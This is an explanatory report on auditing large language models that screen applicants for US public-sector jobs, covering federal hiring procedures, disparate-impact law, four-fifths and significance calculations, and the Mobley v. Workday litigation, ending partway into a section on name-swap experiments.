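# Auditing large language models used to screen job applicants for public agencies

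## How language models screen applicants for public jobs

Public agencies have begun to use large language models to help decide whom to hire. A large language model (LLM) is a computer model, trained on large amounts of text, that reads and writes language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. In hiring, an LLM can summarise a résumé, compare it with the requirements of a post, score it, rank it against others, or question the applicant in a recorded interview. The US federal government, which employs about 1.9 million people and fills roughly 150,000 jobs a year, began using these tools later than large private employers did. States, counties and school districts are also adopting them.

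Auditors gather evidence on whether a screening system treats applicants fairly and selects people who can do the work. What they can audit depends on where the model is used in the hiring process.

### From announcement to offer

Before a federal agency can take applications for a job such as program analyst, a manager writes a position description, which sets out the duties, and a personnel specialist matches it to an official job category that fixes the title and pay. In *Hiring is hard*, Kupor (2026) counts 609 classification standards and more than 150 pay levels. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel office, announced USA Class in the piece. This tool drafts the description from a manager's answers to a few plain questions, using a language model that OPM trained on thousands of older descriptions.

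The agency next does a job analysis, a study of what the work consists of and what knowledge and skill it requires. It uses the analysis to set the minimum qualifications, such as a degree or a year of relevant experience, and to write a crediting plan, the scoring guide that sets how much credit each kind of evidence earns. LLMs can also draft these. Mistakes at this stage matter even though no one has applied yet, because an unnecessary requirement will count against everyone who doesn't meet it, however carefully the later stages apply it.

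The agency then posts the announcement on USAJOBS, the federal job site. Once it closes, according to USAJOBS, the agency reviews each application for eligibility and qualifications. Eligibility covers matters such as citizenship and veteran status. To assess qualifications, the agency checks whether the résumé shows the required experience. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, tells agencies that an LLM can find and extract the relevant lines at this point, summarise them against the criteria, write a rationale for a match, or propose which applicants to reject as unqualified. Extraction leaves the judgement to the official, at least formally, but a proposed rejection already contains most of that judgement.

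Applicants who pass the initial screening receive a score based on a test, a questionnaire, or an expert's reading of the résumé. Staff at the National Institutes of Health check applicants' answers about their own skills against their résumés. An LLM can make that comparison or score written answers against the crediting plan.

Federal agencies turn applicants' scores into decisions under the "rule of many", in force since November 2025. As OPM describes it, every applicant gets a number, eligible veterans get extra points, and the agency lists everyone in order. How far down the list the manager may look depends on which of four methods the agency has picked. FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring* lists them: a cut-off score based on job analysis, a cut-off based on business necessity, a set number of top applicants, or a set percentage of them. OPM's *Rule of Many FAQs* gives an example with a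 cut-off of 95. At that cut-off, a veteran whom the model scores at 91 reaches the manager with five preference points. A non-veteran scored at 96 also reaches the manager but one scored at 94 does not, so two points of noise in the scoring can end an application.

The manager receives the resulting list, called the certificate of eligibles, interviews people from it and chooses whom to hire. An LLM can conduct, transcribe or summarise the interview. Before the offer goes out, someone checks the file for missing documents and procedural errors, and an LLM can do a first check. Local governments hire in much the same way. In Multnomah County, Oregon, reviewers first check minimum qualifications, and hiring managers then usually consider names from an eligibility list in order of rank and score.

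Federal hiring is also becoming more centralised. In GovCIO's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model*, Kupor describes a plan for OPM to initially evaluate candidates and pass the results to agencies. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told department heads that by June 2026 OPM was offering every agency a pool of 3,529 candidates it had already found qualified. CDO Magazine reports a target of making 60% of competitive-service hires through shared certificates. An applicant whom one agency wrongly screens out can still apply to another, but an error in a shared screen closes many openings to that applicant at once.

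### How LLMs differ from earlier screening software

Software has sorted job applications for decades, mostly by fixed rules. A keyword filter passes or fails a résumé based on whether it contains a given term. It will miss an applicant who "forecast the department's spending" if the rule requires "budget analysis", and it will accept the right word used in the wrong sense, which is roughly what went wrong in a résumé-sorting error in US immigration-enforcement hiring. But anyone can read the rule and predict what the filter will do.

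A later kind of tool learns from an employer's past applications and their outcomes. The developer supplies these records, and the software learns which features went with success. This makes past decisions the standard, which is a weakness when those decisions were poor. The US Education Department warned in 2023 that a teacher-hiring system built on poor historical data might disadvantage candidates who would bring both diversity and talent. *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here's How* (Sparks, 2026) repeats the warning for school districts now buying such software.

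An LLM can screen applicants without data on past hiring because it has learned from general text and the agency tells it in ordinary sentences what to look for. It can recognise when two differently worded descriptions refer to the same experience. It is also quick to set up. David Norman, a principal in a two-school district in Morton Grove, Illinois, built a résumé screener on Google's Gemini model without a personnel department to support him.

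That convenience creates new things to check. The instruction to the model becomes part of the selection procedure (any test, score, rule or review that decides who moves forward), so rewording it may change who passes. The same résumé can get different scores on different days. A supplier can update the model while the agency changes nothing. The model's associations between words and people come from text that nobody at the agency chose. Norman sensibly removes identifying details before uploading applications, but Sparks points out that colleges, professional memberships, career gaps and graduation dates can still indicate an applicant's sex, race or age.

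A single tool can also fall into more than one of these categories. Hawai‘i's state personnel office uses a rule-based filter, Autoscreen, that removes people who fail basic requirements but cannot assess a résumé in any detail. In 2025 the office asked software developers for a prototype that would go further. *AI-Powered Screening for Applicant Qualification* (Hawai‘i Department of Human Resources Development, 2025) describes a tool that would label each applicant likely qualified, likely not qualified, or in need of human review, and learn from the office's past qualification decisions. A developer could build this tool on an LLM, and it could still have the weakness of older tools that learn from past decisions.

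### Where agencies use them, and why

At the federal level, three OPM systems matter most. USAJOBS carries job announcements, USA Staffing manages applications from posting to the first day of work, and USA Hire supplies standard assessments. The documented use of LLMs in these systems is in drafting. OPM's *USA Staffing Product Summary* for fiscal year 2026 lists one AI tool, USA Class. A year earlier, OPM's *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025) gave example uses ranging from classifying position descriptions to staff chatbots, but did not include scoring applicants. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, names upcoming features that mainly help people find jobs, such as better search and plain-language job titles and descriptions. Kupor has told agencies not to wait for these changes, and they don't have to.

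The clearest federal case of AI assessing applicants is the Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two-year government posts. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported in September 2026 that the programme was about to start interviewing applicants through CodeSignal, a commercial platform. AI agents would ask standardised questions, record the answers and summarise them for hiring managers to evaluate. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 engineers were at work by mid-November, half the goal for the first cohort. That figure doesn't show how well the AI interviews work, because the government had already hired about 200 people by May, before the interviews began.

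State and local employers mostly buy their software. NEOGOV, a large supplier, counts more than 13,000 public agencies as customers. NEOGOV's *AI for Government HR* advertises AI summaries of candidates that recruiters can scan before opening a résumé, and a separate product that summarises files and flags discrepancies during background investigations. The company says people make every final decision. The customer count is only an upper limit on how many agencies use the AI features, because some stay off until an agency activates them.

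Sparks reports that 53% of 270 school district recruiters use AI tools, according to a nationally representative survey by the EdWeek Research Center. In a connected survey of more than 700 job-seekers, 2% of teachers said they had applied in the past year to a district that uses AI in hiring. The two surveys questioned different people, and "AI tools" may include software that only writes job adverts. Still, the wide gap suggests that many applicants do not know when a model has handled their application. Two widely used products, PowerSchool's Applicant Tracking and HireVue, use AI to match or rank candidates.

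Agencies most often say they use language models to save time. Starr puts the average federal hiring time at 87 days, against a target of 80, and argues that cautious officials overlook the harm done by delay, when applicants take other jobs and posts stay empty. Starr adds that a personnel officer who tried something new would be blamed if it went wrong. Hawai‘i had a backlog of more than 5,500 unread applications. Norman gives a different reason. He told Sparks that he used to favour candidates from his own university, and that scoring redacted résumés against the job description has made him more objective.

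The claim that language models make screening faster is easier to check than the claim that they make it more objective. Faster reading can shorten only part of the wait. An Energy Department official quoted by FedScoop complained of lengthy onboarding, which starts after screening ends. As for objectivity, a manager who stops favouring his old university has removed one bias he knew about, but he cannot tell from his own impression whether the model has introduced others.

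### Duties particular to public employers

Government employers in the United States generally have to hire on merit, while private companies may hire on any basis that employment law allows. Federal law calls for fair and open competition based on ability, knowledge and skills, and Hawai‘i's constitution contains a merit principle that the state's prototype would have had to satisfy. Federal regulations also require agencies to base their selection procedures on job analysis, whether or not they use AI.

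Veterans' preference has no real private-sector counterpart. It adds points to a veteran's score or, where agencies sort applicants into broad quality categories, places veterans ahead of others in the same category. Veterans with certain service-connected disabilities go to the top of the list for most jobs. OPM's *Rule of Many Questions and Answers Clinic* explains that a manager needs an approved exception to choose a non-veteran over a veteran who ranks equal or higher. The preference does not guarantee a job, and FedScoop reports that Pete Waterman, who directs a federal technology-security programme, wrote that it had made Tech Force hiring difficult. Agencies must still apply it by law, and a model that misreads one military document can put the whole list in the wrong order. Kupor therefore requires agencies to verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that AI-assisted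 ranking applies the preference correctly.

The Constitution also applies directly to public employers. A state agency that discriminates by race may violate equal protection as well as employment statutes, and the First Amendment bars political tests for most government jobs. Public-records laws may let outsiders request information about how an agency's screening system works that they could not request from a private firm, though exemptions often protect applicants' files and suppliers' trade secrets.

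Some applicants can also have a decision reconsidered. Kupor's guidance asks agencies to keep each hiring action documented and auditable and to preserve existing ways to have a finding of ineligibility reconsidered, though it creates no new right. For an LLM, a usable record would have to include the model version, the instructions, the application as the model received it, and the output. A reviewer needs these to find out what went wrong the first time, although the decision can be redone without them.

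### The questions an audit can ask

The most direct question for an auditor is whether the model treats similar applicants alike. To test this, the auditor can change only the name on a résumé, so that it suggests a different race or sex, and compare the scores. Researchers call this a correspondence experiment, though "name-swap experiment" is plainer. It isolates the effect of the name, but because it uses invented or altered applications, it cannot show what happened to the people who actually applied.

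To check whether a model favors one group over another, an auditor needs each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. If 200 of 400 men pass and 105 of 300 women pass, the rates are 50% and 35%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A gap like this can appear even when the model ignores names, because fewer women may meet a neutral requirement. Whether the gap is justified depends on whether the requirement matters for the job.

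Validity is how far the evidence supports using a score to judge fitness for the work. The usual test compares scores at hiring with later job performance. Hawai‘i proposed a different standard, 85 to 90% agreement with human reviewers. This is defensible for minimum qualifications, since a trained examiner should be able to judge correctly whether someone holds a licence. But across a backlog of 5,500 applications, the model and the examiners would still disagree on between 550 and 825. No one can tell from the agreement rate which side was wrong, whether the errors fell mostly on one group, or whether the people who passed would do the job well.

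Reliability is how consistently the model gives the same application the same score. An auditor can test it cheaply by running each application several times, then again with the sections reordered or the instructions reworded. Reliability is necessary for validity, because scores that vary widely between runs cannot predict much, but it is far from proof of validity, because a model can be consistently wrong.

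OPM's August 2026 guidance treats most hiring uses as outside the government's high-impact category when an official independently reviews the record. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that summaries and recommendations are likely to strongly influence the decision anyway. An audit can test this by giving reviewers the same applications with and without the model's output, planting some errors in the output, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

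## What disparate-impact law asks of a public employer

The legal significance of an impact ratio depends mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A ratio of 0.7 is not unlawful in itself. Congress extended Title VII to federal, state and local governments in 1972, so the same rule applies to a county personnel office and a private retailer.

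Title VII prohibits both disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that passes one group at a lower rate than another without an adequate justification. Telling a model to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names is disparate treatment. An official who tells it to prefer people with unbroken employment, and then finds that fewer women pass, probably hasn't treated anyone differently because of sex, but may have to defend the preference under disparate-impact law.

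LLMs fit awkwardly into the division between disparate treatment and disparate impact. A model may score a résumé lower because the applicant's name suggests a particular race, even if nobody at the agency or the supplier intended this. The score then depends directly on race, but a court hearing a disparate-treatment claim will usually look for a person who intended the result. Most legal complaints about automated screening therefore rely on disparate impact.

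### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school education and passing scores on general tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

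In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court closely examined a study that a paper mill had commissioned to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied, and partly because it covered mostly experienced white workers while the test screened newcomers, many of them Black. An agency has a similar problem if it defends an LLM's quality scores by showing that they agree with past reviewers' judgments.

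In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made it harder for challengers to win disparate-impact cases by requiring them to prove that a practice lacked justification. Previously, the employer had to prove that the practice was justified. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and for the first time wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII.

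### The three steps

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues for narrowing the doctrine. It describes the procedure under the 1991 Act in three steps. The challenger must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

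Suppose a county uses an LLM to score applicants for jobs in its budget office and instructs it to deduct points for employment gaps. Women advance at 70% of the rate of men. A rejected applicant would have to trace the difference to the LLM screen, and ideally to the deduction. The county would then have to show that unbroken employment matters for budget work. If it did, the applicant could propose scoring recent budget experience directly and ignoring the gaps. She would have to show that the county would get equally good analysts this way.

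The first step is difficult because hiring has several stages and a disparity at the end could come from any of them. A balanced final result also doesn't excuse a disparity at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees of a state agency had failed a written test at a higher rate than white employees, and the state pointed out that its final promotions had not disadvantaged Black candidates as a group. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence for a test that had shut individuals out. An agency therefore can't rely on its interviewers to make up for a disparity in its screening model.

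Under the 1991 Act, a challenger must identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, unless the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case, the challenger may treat the whole process as one practice. An LLM that reads a résumé, weighs a dozen criteria and returns a single number may fall under this exception. If the agency stores a score for each criterion, it is easier for everyone to find the cause of a disparity and for the agency to show that a given criterion didn't cause it.

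The words "for the position in question" matter when the same instructions are used for many jobs. A preference for polished prose may be defensible when hiring a press officer but hard to defend when hiring a groundskeeper. For the last step, LLMs make alternatives unusually easy to try, because an agency can rerun the same applications under different instructions overnight. A challenger could do the same with access to the model and the files, but applicants rarely have that access. Rerunning the applications shows how an alternative changes the selection rates, but not whether the people selected would do the work as well.

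### How large a disparity has to be

The Act sets no threshold for how large a difference must be to count. In 1978 the EEOC (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which administers Title VII), the Labor and Justice Departments, and the Civil Service Commission (OPM's predecessor) addressed this in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The four-fifths rule comes from these Guidelines, where a disparity of this kind is called adverse impact. A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

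Statisticians judge whether chance could explain a gap by comparing it with the variation they would expect if both groups really had the same pass rate. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of applicants, and $p$ the selection rate for everyone together. Then

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

If the groups had equal rates, a value of $z$ above about 1.96 would arise by chance less than one time in forty, or one time in twenty counting gaps in either direction. Courts often refer instead to a difference of two or three standard deviations, a phrase from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 jury selection case.

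Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 45 of 200 in group B advance at a large agency. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The combined rate is 345 out of 1,200, or 28.75%, which gives a standard error of about 0.035 for the difference in rates. Dividing the gap of 0.075 by that standard error gives a $z$ of about 2.1. At an agency a fifth of the size, where 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 9 of 40 in group B advance, the rates and the ratio are the same, but $z$ is about 0.96.

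| Advancing in group A | Advancing in group B | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 45 of 200 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| 60 of 200 | 9 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.41 to 1.38 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 520 of 2,000 | 0.87 | 3.6 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

The small agency fails the four-fifths rule but passes the significance test. The very large pool in the last row passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test, which matters for a federal screen that many agencies share. An auditor who reports only one of the two figures can therefore reach either conclusion, even with correct arithmetic.

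A small agency has too little data to show much of anything. If one more person in group B had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the agency would have met the four-fifths rule. For $z$ to pass 1.96, the number advancing from group B would have had to fall to 5 of the 40, which would have made the ratio about 0.42. If the tool's true pass rates for the two groups are 30% and 22.5%, an audit of this size will detect the difference about one time in seven. Even an audit of the agency with 1,200 applicants would detect it only a little more than half the time.

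A finding of "no statistically significant disparity" is therefore weak reassurance from a town that hires a few dozen people a year. The town could combine several rounds of hiring, provided the model version, instructions and cut-off stayed much the same throughout. Five rounds like the one above would reach the size of the larger example. Agencies that share a tool and settings could also combine their figures. If neither is possible, an agency should report the range of disparities consistent with its data, which for the small agency runs from a severe disadvantage for group B to a clear advantage.

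Larger agencies have to watch for false positives. If an auditor makes ten independent comparisons across groups and hiring stages, and no real differences exist, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

### Constitutional claims and race-conscious fixes

Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), applicants rejected by a public employer generally cannot also sue under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection on the basis of impact alone. The police department in Washington, D.C., used a written test of verbal ability to choose recruits. Black applicants, who failed it about four times as often as white applicants, challenged it under the Constitution. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more heavily. The challenger must also show that the rule stems from a discriminatory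 purpose.

An applicant rejected by a police department's LLM could use a statistical disparity to start a Title VII case, but would need evidence of discriminatory purpose for a constitutional one. That evidence could include instructions that mention race, or messages in which officials discuss the result they want. Selection rates would help but would seldom be enough alone.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an agency may do once it discovers a disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Court held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before it takes a race-conscious step like this one. New Haven lacked that evidence, so discarding the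 results was itself disparate treatment.

The *Ricci* majority left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By that reasoning, an agency may try several sets of instructions on old or invented applications and drop a criterion that screens people out for no good reason. Rewriting a ranked list after seeing the race of the people at the top is much riskier legally. The 1991 Act separately prohibits adjusting scores, or setting different cut-offs, by race or sex on employment-related tests. If the LLM's score counts as such a test, an instruction to add five points for members of a group that scored badly would almost certainly break that rule.

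### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC applies them. On 9 June the office answered that they are not. T. Elliot Gaiser and Joshua Craddock, who signed the opinion, argued that the statute itself can stand, but only if it is read much more narrowly.

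Gaiser and Craddock argue that nearly every qualification affects some group more than another, so an employer who faces liability for unequal results will be tempted to adjust the results by race, as New Haven did. The government, they add, may not discriminate by race or push others into doing so. To avoid this conflict, they treat disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent. In their view, an employer should be liable only when the disparity, together with the lack of any good explanation, makes intentional discrimination significantly likely. They take this approach from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci* and from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

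The Office of Legal Counsel then corrects each of the three steps. In its view, the challenger must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must plead facts showing this from the start. To meet the business necessity test, a practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related. Finally, the challenger's alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably open to debate, the employer wins.

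Under these changes, the county budget office would need only a plausible explanation for favoring people with unbroken employment, rather than data showing that they do better budget work. The applicant would need strong proof that a different scoring method picks equally good analysts, which is nearly impossible to provide without the files or any record of how past hires performed. The opinion leaves employers open to liability for arbitrary practices, so evidence that a model gives the same résumé very different scores on different days might still hurt the county, since it would be hard to argue that such scoring isn't arbitrary.

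Gaiser and Craddock are especially critical of validation studies, which employers conduct to show that a procedure measures fitness for the job. They count 34, 19 and 25 essential items of documentation for the three kinds of validity evidence the Guidelines recognise, and they agree with Gail Heriot, a law professor, that a typical employer would find the requirements incomprehensible. The Guidelines do not require these studies where a procedure has no adverse impact, but the two lawyers reply that employers often can't know this until they have analysed their results by group, and that almost every practice affects some group.

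The complaint about paperwork has some merit, because a small agency couldn't produce the kind of criterion study the Guidelines describe, and many large ones don't. That burden is a reason to simplify the documents, but not to presume that an untested procedure works, especially a new one. The opinion's examples of presumptively job-related procedures, such as background checks, SAT scores and knowledge tests, are familiar and have contents a judge can read, whereas nobody can read an LLM's score that way.

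The opinion binds the executive branch by custom but does not bind judges. *Griggs* remains Supreme Court precedent, and in that case the Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had cleared it of discriminatory intent. Gaiser and Craddock answer that the facts were suspicious anyway, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That may be so, but the Court didn't rest its decision on those facts. The opinion also lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation as presumptively job-related, though they closely resemble the two requirements the Court rejected in *Griggs*.

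A test that requires only that a practice be convenient or helpful is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act. Congress stated that the Act's purpose was to codify business necessity and job-relatedness as the Supreme Court had understood them in *Griggs* and later cases before *Wards Cove*. The decisions the opinion relies on most concern other statutes, which cover housing and voting.

Judges may still accept the argument. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, and in *Ricci* it left the constitutional question open. *Callais* suggests that the present Court is willing to read intent into statutes about results. Until it does so for Title VII, the statute remains as it was before June 2026, and private plaintiffs can sue under it.

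The loss of federal enforcement matters more for public employers than for companies. Under Title VII, the EEOC can investigate a state or local government, but only the Attorney General can sue one on the federal government's behalf. The Justice Department, which wrote the opinion, would therefore have to bring any federal suit against a state police force or a city hall. Without federal enforcement, rejected applicants have to bring these cases themselves, and they often do not know that a model read their application.

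### What has happened to the federal rules

Federal enforcement began to change direction with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. A year earlier, the EEOC had supported an applicant suing a maker of screening software and had cited its own guidance, since deleted, on measuring the adverse impact of algorithms.

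In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers recipients of federal money. The June opinion extended the policy to employment. In announcing it, the department linked the opinion to the executive order and told businesses that using aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and similar tools does not violate Title VII simply because the results differ between groups.

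OPM followed in July 2026, deleting the Uniform Guidelines from the federal government's personnel regulations. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and allowed 60 days for comments before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule. Agencies must still base their hiring practices on job analysis and professional standards, relate them to the work, and avoid unlawful discrimination.

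A federal agency that screens applicants with an LLM must still be able to connect the screen to a job analysis, which is much of what a content-validity study under the Guidelines involves. But OPM regulations no longer direct the agency to the four-fifths rule or to a standard for its evidence. A job analysis can support the instructions given to a model, but the agency will learn whether the model followed them equally well for everyone only if it chooses to compare selection rates.

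OPM's rule does not affect state and local governments, which look to the EEOC's copy of the Guidelines. The EEOC appears to be moving to withdraw that copy too. In October 2026 it sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). That review appears to be the latest step, so as of early December the Guidelines still seem to be in force outside federal hiring. The EEOC has also moved to end related rules. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*), and in July it proposed to end the annual workforce reports that large employers file by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

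If the Guidelines are withdrawn, the 0.8 threshold will lose its official status. Expert witnesses could still testify in court about impact ratios and significance tests. Employers would lose the predictability of a published standard and some protection, since they could no longer defend a procedure by showing that it met the government's current criteria. State anti-discrimination law may also impose duties that no federal agency can repeal.

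### Who is liable when a vendor's tool does the screening

An agency that buys a screening tool is still liable, as the employer, for how it selects people. The Supreme Court said in 1978, in a case against Los Angeles's water and power department, that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by handing a discriminatory programme to someone else. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American case on automated hiring, is whether the vendor is liable too.

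Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and screen applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday and none of the employers.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the central claims against Workday, a software vendor, to proceed. Federal discrimination law defines an employer to include its agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent when employers delegate to it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to advance. In her view, it makes no difference whether the agent uses people or software. She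 contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet maker, which takes no part in deciding whom to hire when an employer uses its program to sort applicants by birthdate and delete everyone over forty.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

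Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, and she rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency. She let his disparate-impact claims proceed because his account was plausible, which is all that a complaint needs at that stage. A long run of rejections is weaker statistical evidence than it looks, since a person with an independent 3% chance at each job would be turned down by 100 employers in a row about one time in twenty.

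In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The order describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that the tool does not recommend anyone and that employers decide. Judge Lin replied that taking part in the decision covers more than automatically rejecting applicants. This matters to agencies that rely on a human reviewer for legal protection, because a vendor's rating can be part of the selection procedure even when an official makes the final choice.

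*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the collective covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI because an employer had turned the feature on. The collective excludes anyone screened only by criteria the employer chose, because in that case Workday is in the same position as the spreadsheet company. LLMs will make this distinction harder to apply. When a personnel officer writes "prefer candidates with leadership potential", the criterion is the employer's, but what counts as leadership on a résumé depends on the model. And when a school principal builds a screener on a general-purpose model, the model's developer may not know that anyone is hiring with it. The *Mobley* rulings don't settle who is responsible in either situation.

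In 2026, Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, in an order that Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* dates to 6 March. HR Dive reports that Workday had pointed to failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the law, but Lin found that the Supreme Court had rejected that argument in similar cases. Two federal appeals courts, one covering Illinois and the other Florida, have held that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the law. Workday asked to appeal the question immediately, and Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

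On 22 June, less than two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she found a sufficient connection to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. The Justice Department's opinion does not cover the age claim. Gaiser and Craddock expressly excluded age discrimination because the Constitution treats classifications by age more leniently than those by race.

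The applicants have had less success in getting evidence, and Strydom describes two rulings that limit what they can obtain. Workday does not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the customers and is stored in accounts that Workday may not freely enter. It also does not have to hand over its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that it will have access to a vendor's internal testing when it has to defend its own hiring.

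In September, Dayton's BIN 1340 covered the plaintiffs' attempt to turn the case into a nationwide class action in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained in the case doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

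The last point could be serious, since causation is part of the first step of any disparate-impact case. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But most employers reject or ignore most applicants, so the comparison would be informative only if it gave the rates, by age, for similar jobs in both groups. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

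Vendor liability could matter most to older people who apply to state agencies. In *Kimel v. Florida Board of Regents* (2000), the Supreme Court held that states are immune from private suits for damages under the federal age-discrimination law. Cities and counties have no such immunity, and states have none against Title VII claims. A private company that screens applicants for a state has no obvious claim to the state's immunity. Under Lin's reading, an applicant rejected because of age might therefore be able to recover damages from the vendor that he could not recover from the state.

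## Name-swap experiments on race and gender

Hiring records can show that a screening model passes fewer women or fewer Black applicants, but they seldom show why. A name-swap experiment tests one possible cause, that signs of race or gender affect the model's output. Social scientists have used the method on human decision-makers for at least fifty years, in housing as well as hiring. It is far cheaper to run on a language model, which can score thousands of applications in a day.

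### How the experiment works

An auditor starts with real applications for the job and the instructions the agency gives the model. She makes two versions of each application that differ only in what signals race or gender, usually the name, pronouns and titles such as "Ms." The model scores each version in a separate session. The auditor subtracts one score from the other for each application, then averages the differences.

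If $d_i$ is the difference for application $i$, $n$ is the number of pairs and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the average gap and its standard error are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

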